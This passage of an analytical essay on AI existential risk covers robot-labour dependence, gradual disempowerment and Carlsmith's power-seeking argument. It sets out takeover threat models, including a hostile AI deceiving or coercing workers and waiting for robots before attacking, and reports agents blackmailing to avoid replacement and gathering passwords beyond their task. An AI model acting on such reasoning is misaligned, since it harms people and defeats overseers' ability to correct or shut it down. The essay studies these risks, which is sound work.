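The size of a robot workforce depends as much on how long the robots last as on how many are made. Cotra believes factories make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would make about 10 million a year after a decade. If each robot lasted ten years, that rate of production could sustain a workforce of 100 million. If each robot broke beyond repair after a week, only about 200,000 would be working at any one time.

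Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that chip companies have good reasons to train AI on these workers' skills, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Machines may do 95% of a job without coming close to doing it alone. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, she points out that farm machinery has multiplied harvests, yet output would still fall to zero if nobody could do any farm work. Lee expects people and robots to keep sharing work in this way. A mine in Chile might need a person for only 1% of its tasks, but that person has to be at the mine.

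Meta's trials support Lee's view for now, because the robots still need supervision even though a data centre is a tidy indoor workplace and Meta badly wants robots there. However, most of Lee's examples come from a period when AI was improving much more slowly. A 50-year forecast also depends on the assumption that huge numbers of far better AI researchers would do little to speed up robotics.

### Human workers for an AI ruler

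Cotra does not think a takeover requires self-sufficiency. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and an AI system that wanted power but had no particular wish to kill anyone could rely on human labour too.

An AI system might not need skilled workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes workers who wear cameras and microphones while an AI system tells them what to do. This would probably come before full automation, because it requires better software but not better robots. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a rogue AI paying people to carry out its tasks while wearing gloves with sensors, which would supply data for training robots.

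An AI system could get people to work in several ways:

- **Payment** is the simplest, and workers might not know or care who is paying. It works only while the money still buys something, so an AI system that wrecked the economy would lose it.
- **Deception** might require very little change to ordinary work. Google's technicians already follow repair instructions from an AI system, and if a hostile system sent the same instruction to replace a cable, it would look no different.
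- **Threats** could make people obey without agreeing, but the AI system would need some believable means of hurting them.
- **Persuasion** would let an AI system win people's willing support, and researchers have tested it most directly.

The number of workers AI systems need makes a great difference. If thousands or hundreds were enough, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the systems running. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the necessary jobs are scattered around the world. Keeping tens of millions of people at work would require something close to a government.

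### What the persuasion experiments found

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved their ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved ratings by about 8 points, professional canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by 5.

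The debaters had been paid to prepare, could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and had practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost. The AI's replies were more than five times as long as theirs and appeared almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

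The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

These effects were short-lived. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new donation decision.

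A second team, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), tested whether AI could change people's minds without their noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use and, after four weeks, randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

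| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in support in a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The change of 1 point is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was weak partly because 40% of the group never came across the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument came across it more than twice as often as those with few, and were no more persuaded. The group also found its chatbot slightly more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

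Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot were restrained and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Still, their result counts against the idea that an AI system could quietly steer millions of people through everyday conversations. It is less informative about a determined effort to win over one general or chief executive.

### From one listener to a society

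Getting someone to give away 21 pence more of an unexpected £1 is far easier than getting them to keep a power station running for a hostile AI system. The AI system would need that worker's help every day for years, while friends, officials and other AI systems argued against giving it. It would also have to stop workers from organising a strike and soldiers from siding with them.

On the other hand, rulers don't have to persuade most of the people they rule. Byrnes gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who gained control of a vast country with no more than human intelligence and charisma. Byrnes's critic replied that Stalin already held a powerful post in the ruling party, spent years building and breaking alliances, and never had to create an economy from nothing. The example shows that a takeover may not need superhuman persuasion, but Stalin also had an office whose orders people were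 used to obeying.

An AI system could gain authority over workers if leaders relied on its advice or companies let it manage their staff. Most employees do what their managers tell them without needing to be persuaded, so the experiments' 14-minute debates don't measure this authority, which is the most likely source of an AI system's power over workers. They do suggest that if people took the authority away, the system would struggle to get workers to comply through persuasion alone.

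### A safeguard, a delay or a reason to wait

Human labour is a safeguard against extinction as long as AI systems can't replace it, but it protects people only from a system that needs to keep running to achieve its goals. OpenAI's agents in July were trying to pass a test within a fixed amount of computing time. A system with such a short-term goal would have little reason to preserve the human labour that would supply its electricity the following year.

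AI systems' dependence on people is a weaker safeguard against takeover. Power workers could switch off a hostile AI system, but they would have to know that it was hostile and agree to act. Cutting its electricity might also leave their own homes and hospitals without power.

Cotra thinks the safeguard won't last long. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, an online summary of an interview with her, reports that she expects AI systems to surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She thinks they could then use human labour to build robots, and within another one or two years run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without people. Lee thinks producing enough cheap, repairable humanoid robots would take 10 to 20 years, even after someone builds one that works as well as a person.

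The length of the delay could affect how an AI system behaves. In the earlier example of a pathogen attack, the AI system had a 6% chance of success without robots and 54% with them. Suppose it also has a 30% chance each year of being caught or replaced. Waiting would give it better odds than attacking now if the robots arrived within about six years, because 0.54 × 0.7⁶ is slightly more than 6%. If they were 50 years away, it would almost certainly be caught or replaced first, and it might do better to go on cooperating.

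If Cotra is right about the dates, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI system was safe, since a hostile but patient system would also help people build robots. She suggests tracking how many people AI systems still need, and how quickly that number falls. Companies could deliberately keep people in some essential jobs, such as restarting power stations by hand. They would pay for the extra wages and delays, and a competitor that automated the same jobs could charge less.

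## Gradual loss of control without an attack

In most of the pathways described so far, an AI system works against people at some point, for example by hiding its goals or releasing a pathogen. Two papers argue that people could lose control even if no AI system does this. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes many AI systems each doing limited harm until society is too weak to survive a shock. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), AI systems may do their jobs well, but people still lose influence because institutions no longer need them.

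### One great disaster or many small ones

Kasirzadeh calls the usual view the **decisive hypothesis**. It holds that a superintelligent AI system could cause an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In her main example, from Bostrom, a system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. Under her alternative, the **accumulative hypothesis**, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

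These disruptions come from many AI systems with no common plan. Each affects only part of society at first, such as the news or the banks, and they make each other worse when they interact. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which do great damage together although each one seems minor. Her hypothesis also connects the debates about AI ethics and existential risk, which researchers usually keep apart. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that the ethical problems raised by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, problems such as surveillance and disinformation could accumulate into an existential threat.

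### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms in it.

| Harm | The situation by 2040 | What people would lack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreement about what is happening |
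| Insecurity | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories make deadlier pathogens with AI, and faked messages look real | Dependable services and communication |
| Surveillance and erosion of Trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do | Willingness to believe the authorities |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy | Savings, and help from abroad |
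| Rights infringement | AI systems profile people unfairly, and many are afraid to speak out | Early warning from critics |

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot, while years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Once-minor errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

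A made-up calculation shows how survivable harms could combine into a much larger risk. Suppose that five things protect a country during a long blackout: backup power, believable news, savings, public order and foreign help. If each has a 10% chance of failing independently, all five will fail in one blackout out of 100,000. If AI raises each chance to 50%, all five will fail in one out of 32. In reality the failures would not be independent, since people without savings or believable news are more likely to riot.

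However, the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms contribute. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the one in her scenario is enormous. Losing electricity on three continents would be among the worst disasters in history even for a healthy society. People have recovered from the fall of earlier civilisations, so she also has to explain why this collapse would be permanent. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years.

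The scenario is also an odd kind of loss of control, because people would lose control of AI mainly by no longer being organised enough to govern anything. AI systems would not be running the world afterwards, since blackouts on that scale would shut down many data centres too.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that might keep working very well. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence will disappear, and votes and purchases may count for less.

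Most people get their income from work, and that income gives them some influence over what companies produce. Companies that replace workers with AI will also have reasons to remove people from decisions, because a company that waits for human approval will lose business to a faster one. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the companies. He argues that all income would go to human owners of capital if AI systems earned no wages, and that governments could tax those wages at more than 50% if they did. Kulveit replied that both answers rely on a state that keeps protecting people's property and collecting taxes for their benefit. A defender of his view added that a worker robbed of savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

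The argument about culture is more original. Groups whose beliefs made them unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out, which limited how harmful a culture could become. Davidson agrees that this limit would disappear if machines did the work. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch. Davidson expects people to keep control as long as they have the money, because they will pay for what is good for them. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. He cites anonymous social media accounts, run by people with little money in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing debate in the United States.

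Governments have needed people's taxes and cooperation. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated security forces would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some governments that live on oil revenue can neglect theirs. Officials might also rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. Davidson accepts much of this, but expects power to pass to a small group of human politicians and owners.

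Changes in one of these areas could speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win friendlier laws and attitudes, which bring more profit. A remedy in one area can also strain another. If governments replaced lost wages with a payment to every citizen, people's income would depend on politics just as their political influence was shrinking. Davidson asked why the three areas, which are fairly healthy now, wouldn't keep each other healthy instead. The best answer is that competition rewards whoever hands over work first, but we can only guess how strong that pressure would be.

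### Where someone could intervene

A reader of the authors' post about *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) provides a simple one. AI becomes capable, organisations adopt it widely, and people lose their jobs, then can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. The table combines these steps with remedies from the wider debate.

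| Step | Possible intervention | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable of most work | Limit its development | The same abilities are useful, so few people want limits |
| Organisations adopt it | Keep people in charge of important decisions | Competitors may not |
| People lose their jobs | Tax AI income, or give everyone shares | Governments must still answer to citizens |
| People can't afford necessities | Provide for them | An income doesn't give people a say |

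In Chin's model of a sudden takeover, it is best to intervene early, by halting the development of dangerous systems. For a gradual loss of control, Chin thinks most of the effort has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Davidson suggests taxing AI to give everyone capital that they would be legally required to keep invested, spending only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, though a later government could still repeal the law.

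Chin's model is mostly about income. A society could pay everyone generously and still ignore what they want, so the model could miss the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Chin uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical comparison. Financial firms had spent years automating their trading. In less than half an hour, a single large sale set off automated trading programs that helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values, and then prices rebounded. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis better than Kulveit's because it was a sudden crisis in a system that had slowly become fragile. It also shows that such a crisis can end quickly if people and institutions can still respond.

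### Why people might not turn back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both papers treat people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he points out that new technology has often led to organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička can imagine "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, in open conflict with "anti-AI radicals". He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union's stronger protections for workers, for instance, may soften job losses there.

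His criticism is mostly fair, but he exaggerates in saying that the two papers include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička also concedes that the effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently.

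Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice they were losing control and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who held back would lose ground to those who did not, and because people would have to act through the same governments and media they were losing control of. Other writers think people might also notice too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might give up authority through steps too subtle to detect in time. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each decision made without people leaves them less able to challenge the next one, until they have votes and formal authority but no real power. This mechanism is plausible but so far only theoretical.

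Davidson's first reaction was that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. He then tried to make the best case against this view and found it "more convincing than I expected". In this scenario, hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop, though none of them would be in immediate danger. Rival countries would not let each other inspect their AI systems closely enough to trust a deal. Many people would have adopted beliefs that made the handover seem right. He still thinks changes this large are unlikely.

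The timing of a backlash may matter more than its strength. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, as Hollywood studios still needed writers in 2023. If AI had already replaced nearly all workers, a general strike would do employers very little harm. People could still vote, protest or boycott products, but they would have lost one of their most effective ways to put pressure on others. Jedlička's historical examples are therefore good evidence that people would resist early on, but much weaker evidence that they could regain their influence after the replacement was complete.

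Even then, the loss might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues prove that people could never regain their influence. That would be very hard to prove, because it is a prediction about every later generation.

### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI (systems that don't do what their developers or users want) or leave a few people holding power. He guesses that everybody losing power to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies might number only a few dozen. He asks why they would compete until they had lost everything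 themselves if they had truthful AI advisers.

Kulveit answers that a government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution rather than the person in charge. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, but the king has almost no say in how they spend the money. A commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a takeover than a quiet, gradual loss, because Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. The objection is strong for the early part of that history, but later monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders could also lose out by accepting a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases.

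A participant in the online discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help, because people could change course once they had decided to, but it would not make them agree. A shopkeeper with an obedient AI could still go bankrupt because a competitor's obedient AI was better at business, and a country could face the same problem with its rivals. The dispute is partly about whether such collective problems become easier to solve when everyone has better advice.

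If Davidson is right, much of gradual disempowerment is an old political problem. People have long fought over who owns what and whom the state serves, using tools such as taxes and elections. The difference would be that rulers could now manage without the people they ruled. It might matter little to an ordinary citizen whether power had passed to machines or to 50 billionaires. But if it had passed to the billionaires, some people could still stop and correct the AI systems, so most of humanity would have lost power without humanity as a whole losing control of AI.

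### How much people already delegate

Research on whether people are handing decisions to AI has just begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions that involved their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. Others treated the AI as an authority. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations that could disempower the user became more common over time, but the researchers could not tell why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have begun to give feedback.

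*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say how widespread such delegation is. It cites a 2019 experiment in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. That result makes large-scale delegation more plausible, but it doesn't show that people were unable to reject the advice.

Some experts take the danger of gradual loss of control seriously, though their opinions are no substitute for measurements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if policies stayed the same and 5% with modest safeguards, partly because of gradual disempowerment. Another worried that people would delegate so much to two companies' products that they would think less for themselves and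 the companies' owners would gain influence.

Most of this evidence is about individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions. They want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and to find the point beyond which that influence is hard to recover. One simple measure would be whether an organisation can still overrule its AI systems and keep working. A hospital could test this by having its staff run the wards without AI for a day, much as it already practises for a power cut. If the staff couldn't complete the test, managers would know that they had handed over more to AI than they intended.

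## Which premises of the general argument are most disputed

People could lose control gradually without any AI system seeking power, but most other pathways involve a system that does. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the case for worrying about such systems into six premises, so critics can say where they think it fails. Carlsmith wrote it in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, which also invited outsiders to review it. He has since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

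### Six premises and a 5% estimate

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to hold by 2070, assuming the earlier premises held.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters |
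|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | They will have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
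| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That outcome will destroy humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He calls this estimate unstable. It moves between 1% and 10% with his mood, and it ranges from 1% to 40% between his lowest and highest plausible inputs. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

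Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the responses of 12 reviewers, a collection he has since extended. He later added the views of 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad and the highest from Nate Soares. (The table leaves out one anonymous reviewer's answer on catastrophe, well below 0.1%, because that reviewer may have misread the premise.)

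Reviewers differed most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but mainly because of Thorstad and that anonymous reviewer. Among the others, answers on these two premises differed by a factor of about five, compared with about nine on timelines and high-impact failures. The reviewers' disagreement was therefore spread across several premises. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. They expected dangerous systems to arrive, but expected people to contain the damage.

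AI progress has weakened the doubts about timelines. By 2026, AI models had out-argued champion debaters, completed hacking tasks that take experts a working day, and pursued plans for several days. They arguably have all three properties already, at least for hacking. If the premises about timelines and incentives are treated as true, Carlsmith's estimate becomes about 10%, and that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the more optimistic reviewers, rises from 0.5% to 2.6%. These figures may still be too low, because Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty partly reflected the hope that researchers would have 50 years to work on the problem.

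Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make a risk look too small. Someone who never puts a premise above 90% can't get more than 53% from six of them, even if they think catastrophe is nearly certain. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem, and notes that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He thinks survival is the conjunctive outcome, because many things have to go right for people to stay in control. Catastrophe and survival can both be conjunctive, since an AI system must complete a series of steps to take over, and people must prevent this every time a capable system tries.

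### Whether AI systems would seek power

Carlsmith's case for expecting AI systems to seek power relies on **instrumental convergence**, the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. An AI system whose goal was to cure cancer and one whose goal was to make paperclips could both use more money and computers, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

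- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Such agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't establish the last claim, the one Carlsmith needs. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection, and note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

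Researchers have many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal. One system was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, but its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

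In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that agents tend to seek power. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room and choose among three outcomes there. If it is equally likely to prefer any of these four outcomes, its favourite will be in the room three times out of four. They proved more generally that an agent usually does better by keeping more options open, and being switched off leaves it with none.

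Thorstad objects that counting options in this way also supports implausible conclusions. Suppose that instead of an off switch the agent has "Dreamland", a place it can never leave, with 97 harmless states such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, the agent's favourite outcome would be in Dreamland 97 times out of 100, so engineers could make most AI systems safe by giving them access to it. If that seems absurd, the number of options must be a poor guide to what a trained system will do. Thorstad also notes that he could help an old lady cross the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her, but he isn't 75% likely to commit a crime just because three of those four options are crimes.

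The philosopher Christian Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose greater power, in several precise senses. But it is not always clear which of two positions gives more power. An agent that likes most outcomes wants to be able to prevent the few it hates, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants to make its few favourites more likely, so nobody can say which ability an agent would choose without knowing its goals.

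This problem mostly disappears near absolute power, because an agent with that much power can achieve almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a good chance of total control. It may be of little use for predicting what systems would do in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for total control. The argument that AI systems would seek power is therefore strongest for Bostrom's superintelligence, and weaker for systems with only partial capabilities and many rivals.

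Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he points out that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. He also notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough reason to worry.

Philosophers also dispute whether a rational system would protect its goals from change. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a rational system would have less reason to resist people who wanted to correct it. Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Claims about convergence depend on what it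 means to "promote" a goal, and he finds that neither of two existing accounts supports the dangerous version of these claims.

Experiments can test some of this. Amadori and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and Palisade Research have found AI systems using hacking or blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

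OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face provides better evidence, because nobody had designed it as a test of power-seeking. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and did it anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o, since a model can give the right moral answer and still act against it. But the agents gathered passwords and access mostly to pass a test. The attack therefore supports the claim that AI systems will seek some power as a means to other goals, but provides almost no evidence that they would seek enough to disempower humanity.

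### Whether capability brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that intelligence would let an AI system take control, even if it sought power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit. They expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

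Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People have gained enormous power through technology and institutions while their brains have hardly changed. AI will add to what people can do, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people with their own AI tools. They also deny that most tasks are like chess, the game in Yudkowsky's argument. They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance in many tasks, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

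"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two testable tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. In persuasion experiments in 2026, AI raised donations more than professional canvassers did, but the sums were small and the effect didn't last. The second prediction has not clearly failed, though it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

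Carlsmith agrees with part of the objection. He writes that moving from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", and that outperforming the best individual doesn't mean outperforming the best organisation. An AI system might lack computing power, have to wait for experiments, or need factories too large to hide. He also points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

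His reply is that AI systems wouldn't need one ruler or one overwhelming technology. Chimpanzees are at humanity's mercy even though no single person rules the world. If most of the best AI systems sought power and also ran most science and industry, he thinks people would be in a precarious position. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand AI systems power voluntarily. That possibility is the best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI systems wouldn't need superior intelligence to get power that people gave them.

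Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. Such tests would expose a system that misunderstood its instructions, but a system that was deliberately hiding its goals could behave well in them. Companies may also be less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, as OpenAI was before the July attack. The argument is strong against a sudden takeover by a system with few resources, but weaker if companies and governments have already given AI systems a great deal of authority.

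### Whether people would correct mistakes in time

Carlsmith sets the threshold for a high-impact failure at $1 trillion in damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The July attack did very little economic damage. Even the internet takeover that Amodei fears, with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would fall below the threshold. So this premise is still untested, and whether it comes true depends partly on how people respond to smaller failures.

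Carlsmith expects some AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. People have limited promising technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States, and countries have avoided cloning humans for ethical reasons. Aschenbrenner thought correcting such failures would be relatively easy unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. He expected help from rival AI systems, better computer security and control over chips. Buterin similarly argues that defenders will also have better technology.

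Soares and Kokotajlo are much more pessimistic. Soares thinks a useful warning could come only from an AI system in a narrow range of ability, strong enough to cause serious harm but too weak to finish what it started. He also doubts that governments and companies would respond well even to a clear warning. Kokotajlo thinks there could easily be no suitable warning at all.

The events of 2026 support both sides. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that a real warning can come with hardly anyone suffering. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, but it has since extended its monitoring. But agents in AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations, and AISI's staff noticed only a week after OpenAI announced the July attack. One warning was not enough to make even a government safety institute's tests secure.

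Carlsmith also compares AI to climate change, where clear evidence hasn't led to enough action. An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, objected that far more people can burn fuel than can build advanced AI, so AI should be easier to control. That was a good point when only a few companies had dangerous models, but it is weaker now that open models are only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking.

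Carlsmith thinks correction could fail even if people recognise the danger. Safer systems may be more expensive or less capable, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. AI systems might also behave well for years after their release, until seeking power became worth the risk of being caught.

The main question is how fast AI improves compared with how fast institutions learn. A company that needs a year to make its systems safe after each serious failure can keep up with AI that becomes substantially more dangerous every three years, but it will fall further behind if AI does so every six months.

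### Whether the loss would be permanent

Thorstad gave disempowerment a probability of only 0.5%, partly because he doubted it would be permanent. History gives this doubt some support. Empires have fallen, dictators have died, and people have often regained rights they had lost.

Carlsmith replies that AI systems could be much harder to remove than human rulers. If an AI system had made enough copies of itself, people might have to shut down the internet or destroy every computer to remove it. He also considers a compromise in which people share power with AI systems they can't defeat, but systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and continuing opportunities to do so. Unlike a dictator, a self-sufficient AI system also wouldn't age or need human soldiers and workers, which makes a permanent loss of human control more plausible.

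Some dispute that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner gave this premise 50%, because the AI systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than people's. The superforecasters gave it 40%. Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence would bring better values. A computer programmed to lose at chess, for example, wouldn't start trying to win just because it became more intelligent. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, particularly if they are conscious, but he wants people to choose this freely.

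A good forecasting record doesn't help much in judging which futures would be valuable. But this premise matters less than it seems. If the superforecasters' 40% were replaced with Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their six estimates would still be only 0.5%. They are optimistic mostly because they believe people will prevent or contain major failures.

### What is known about why experts disagree

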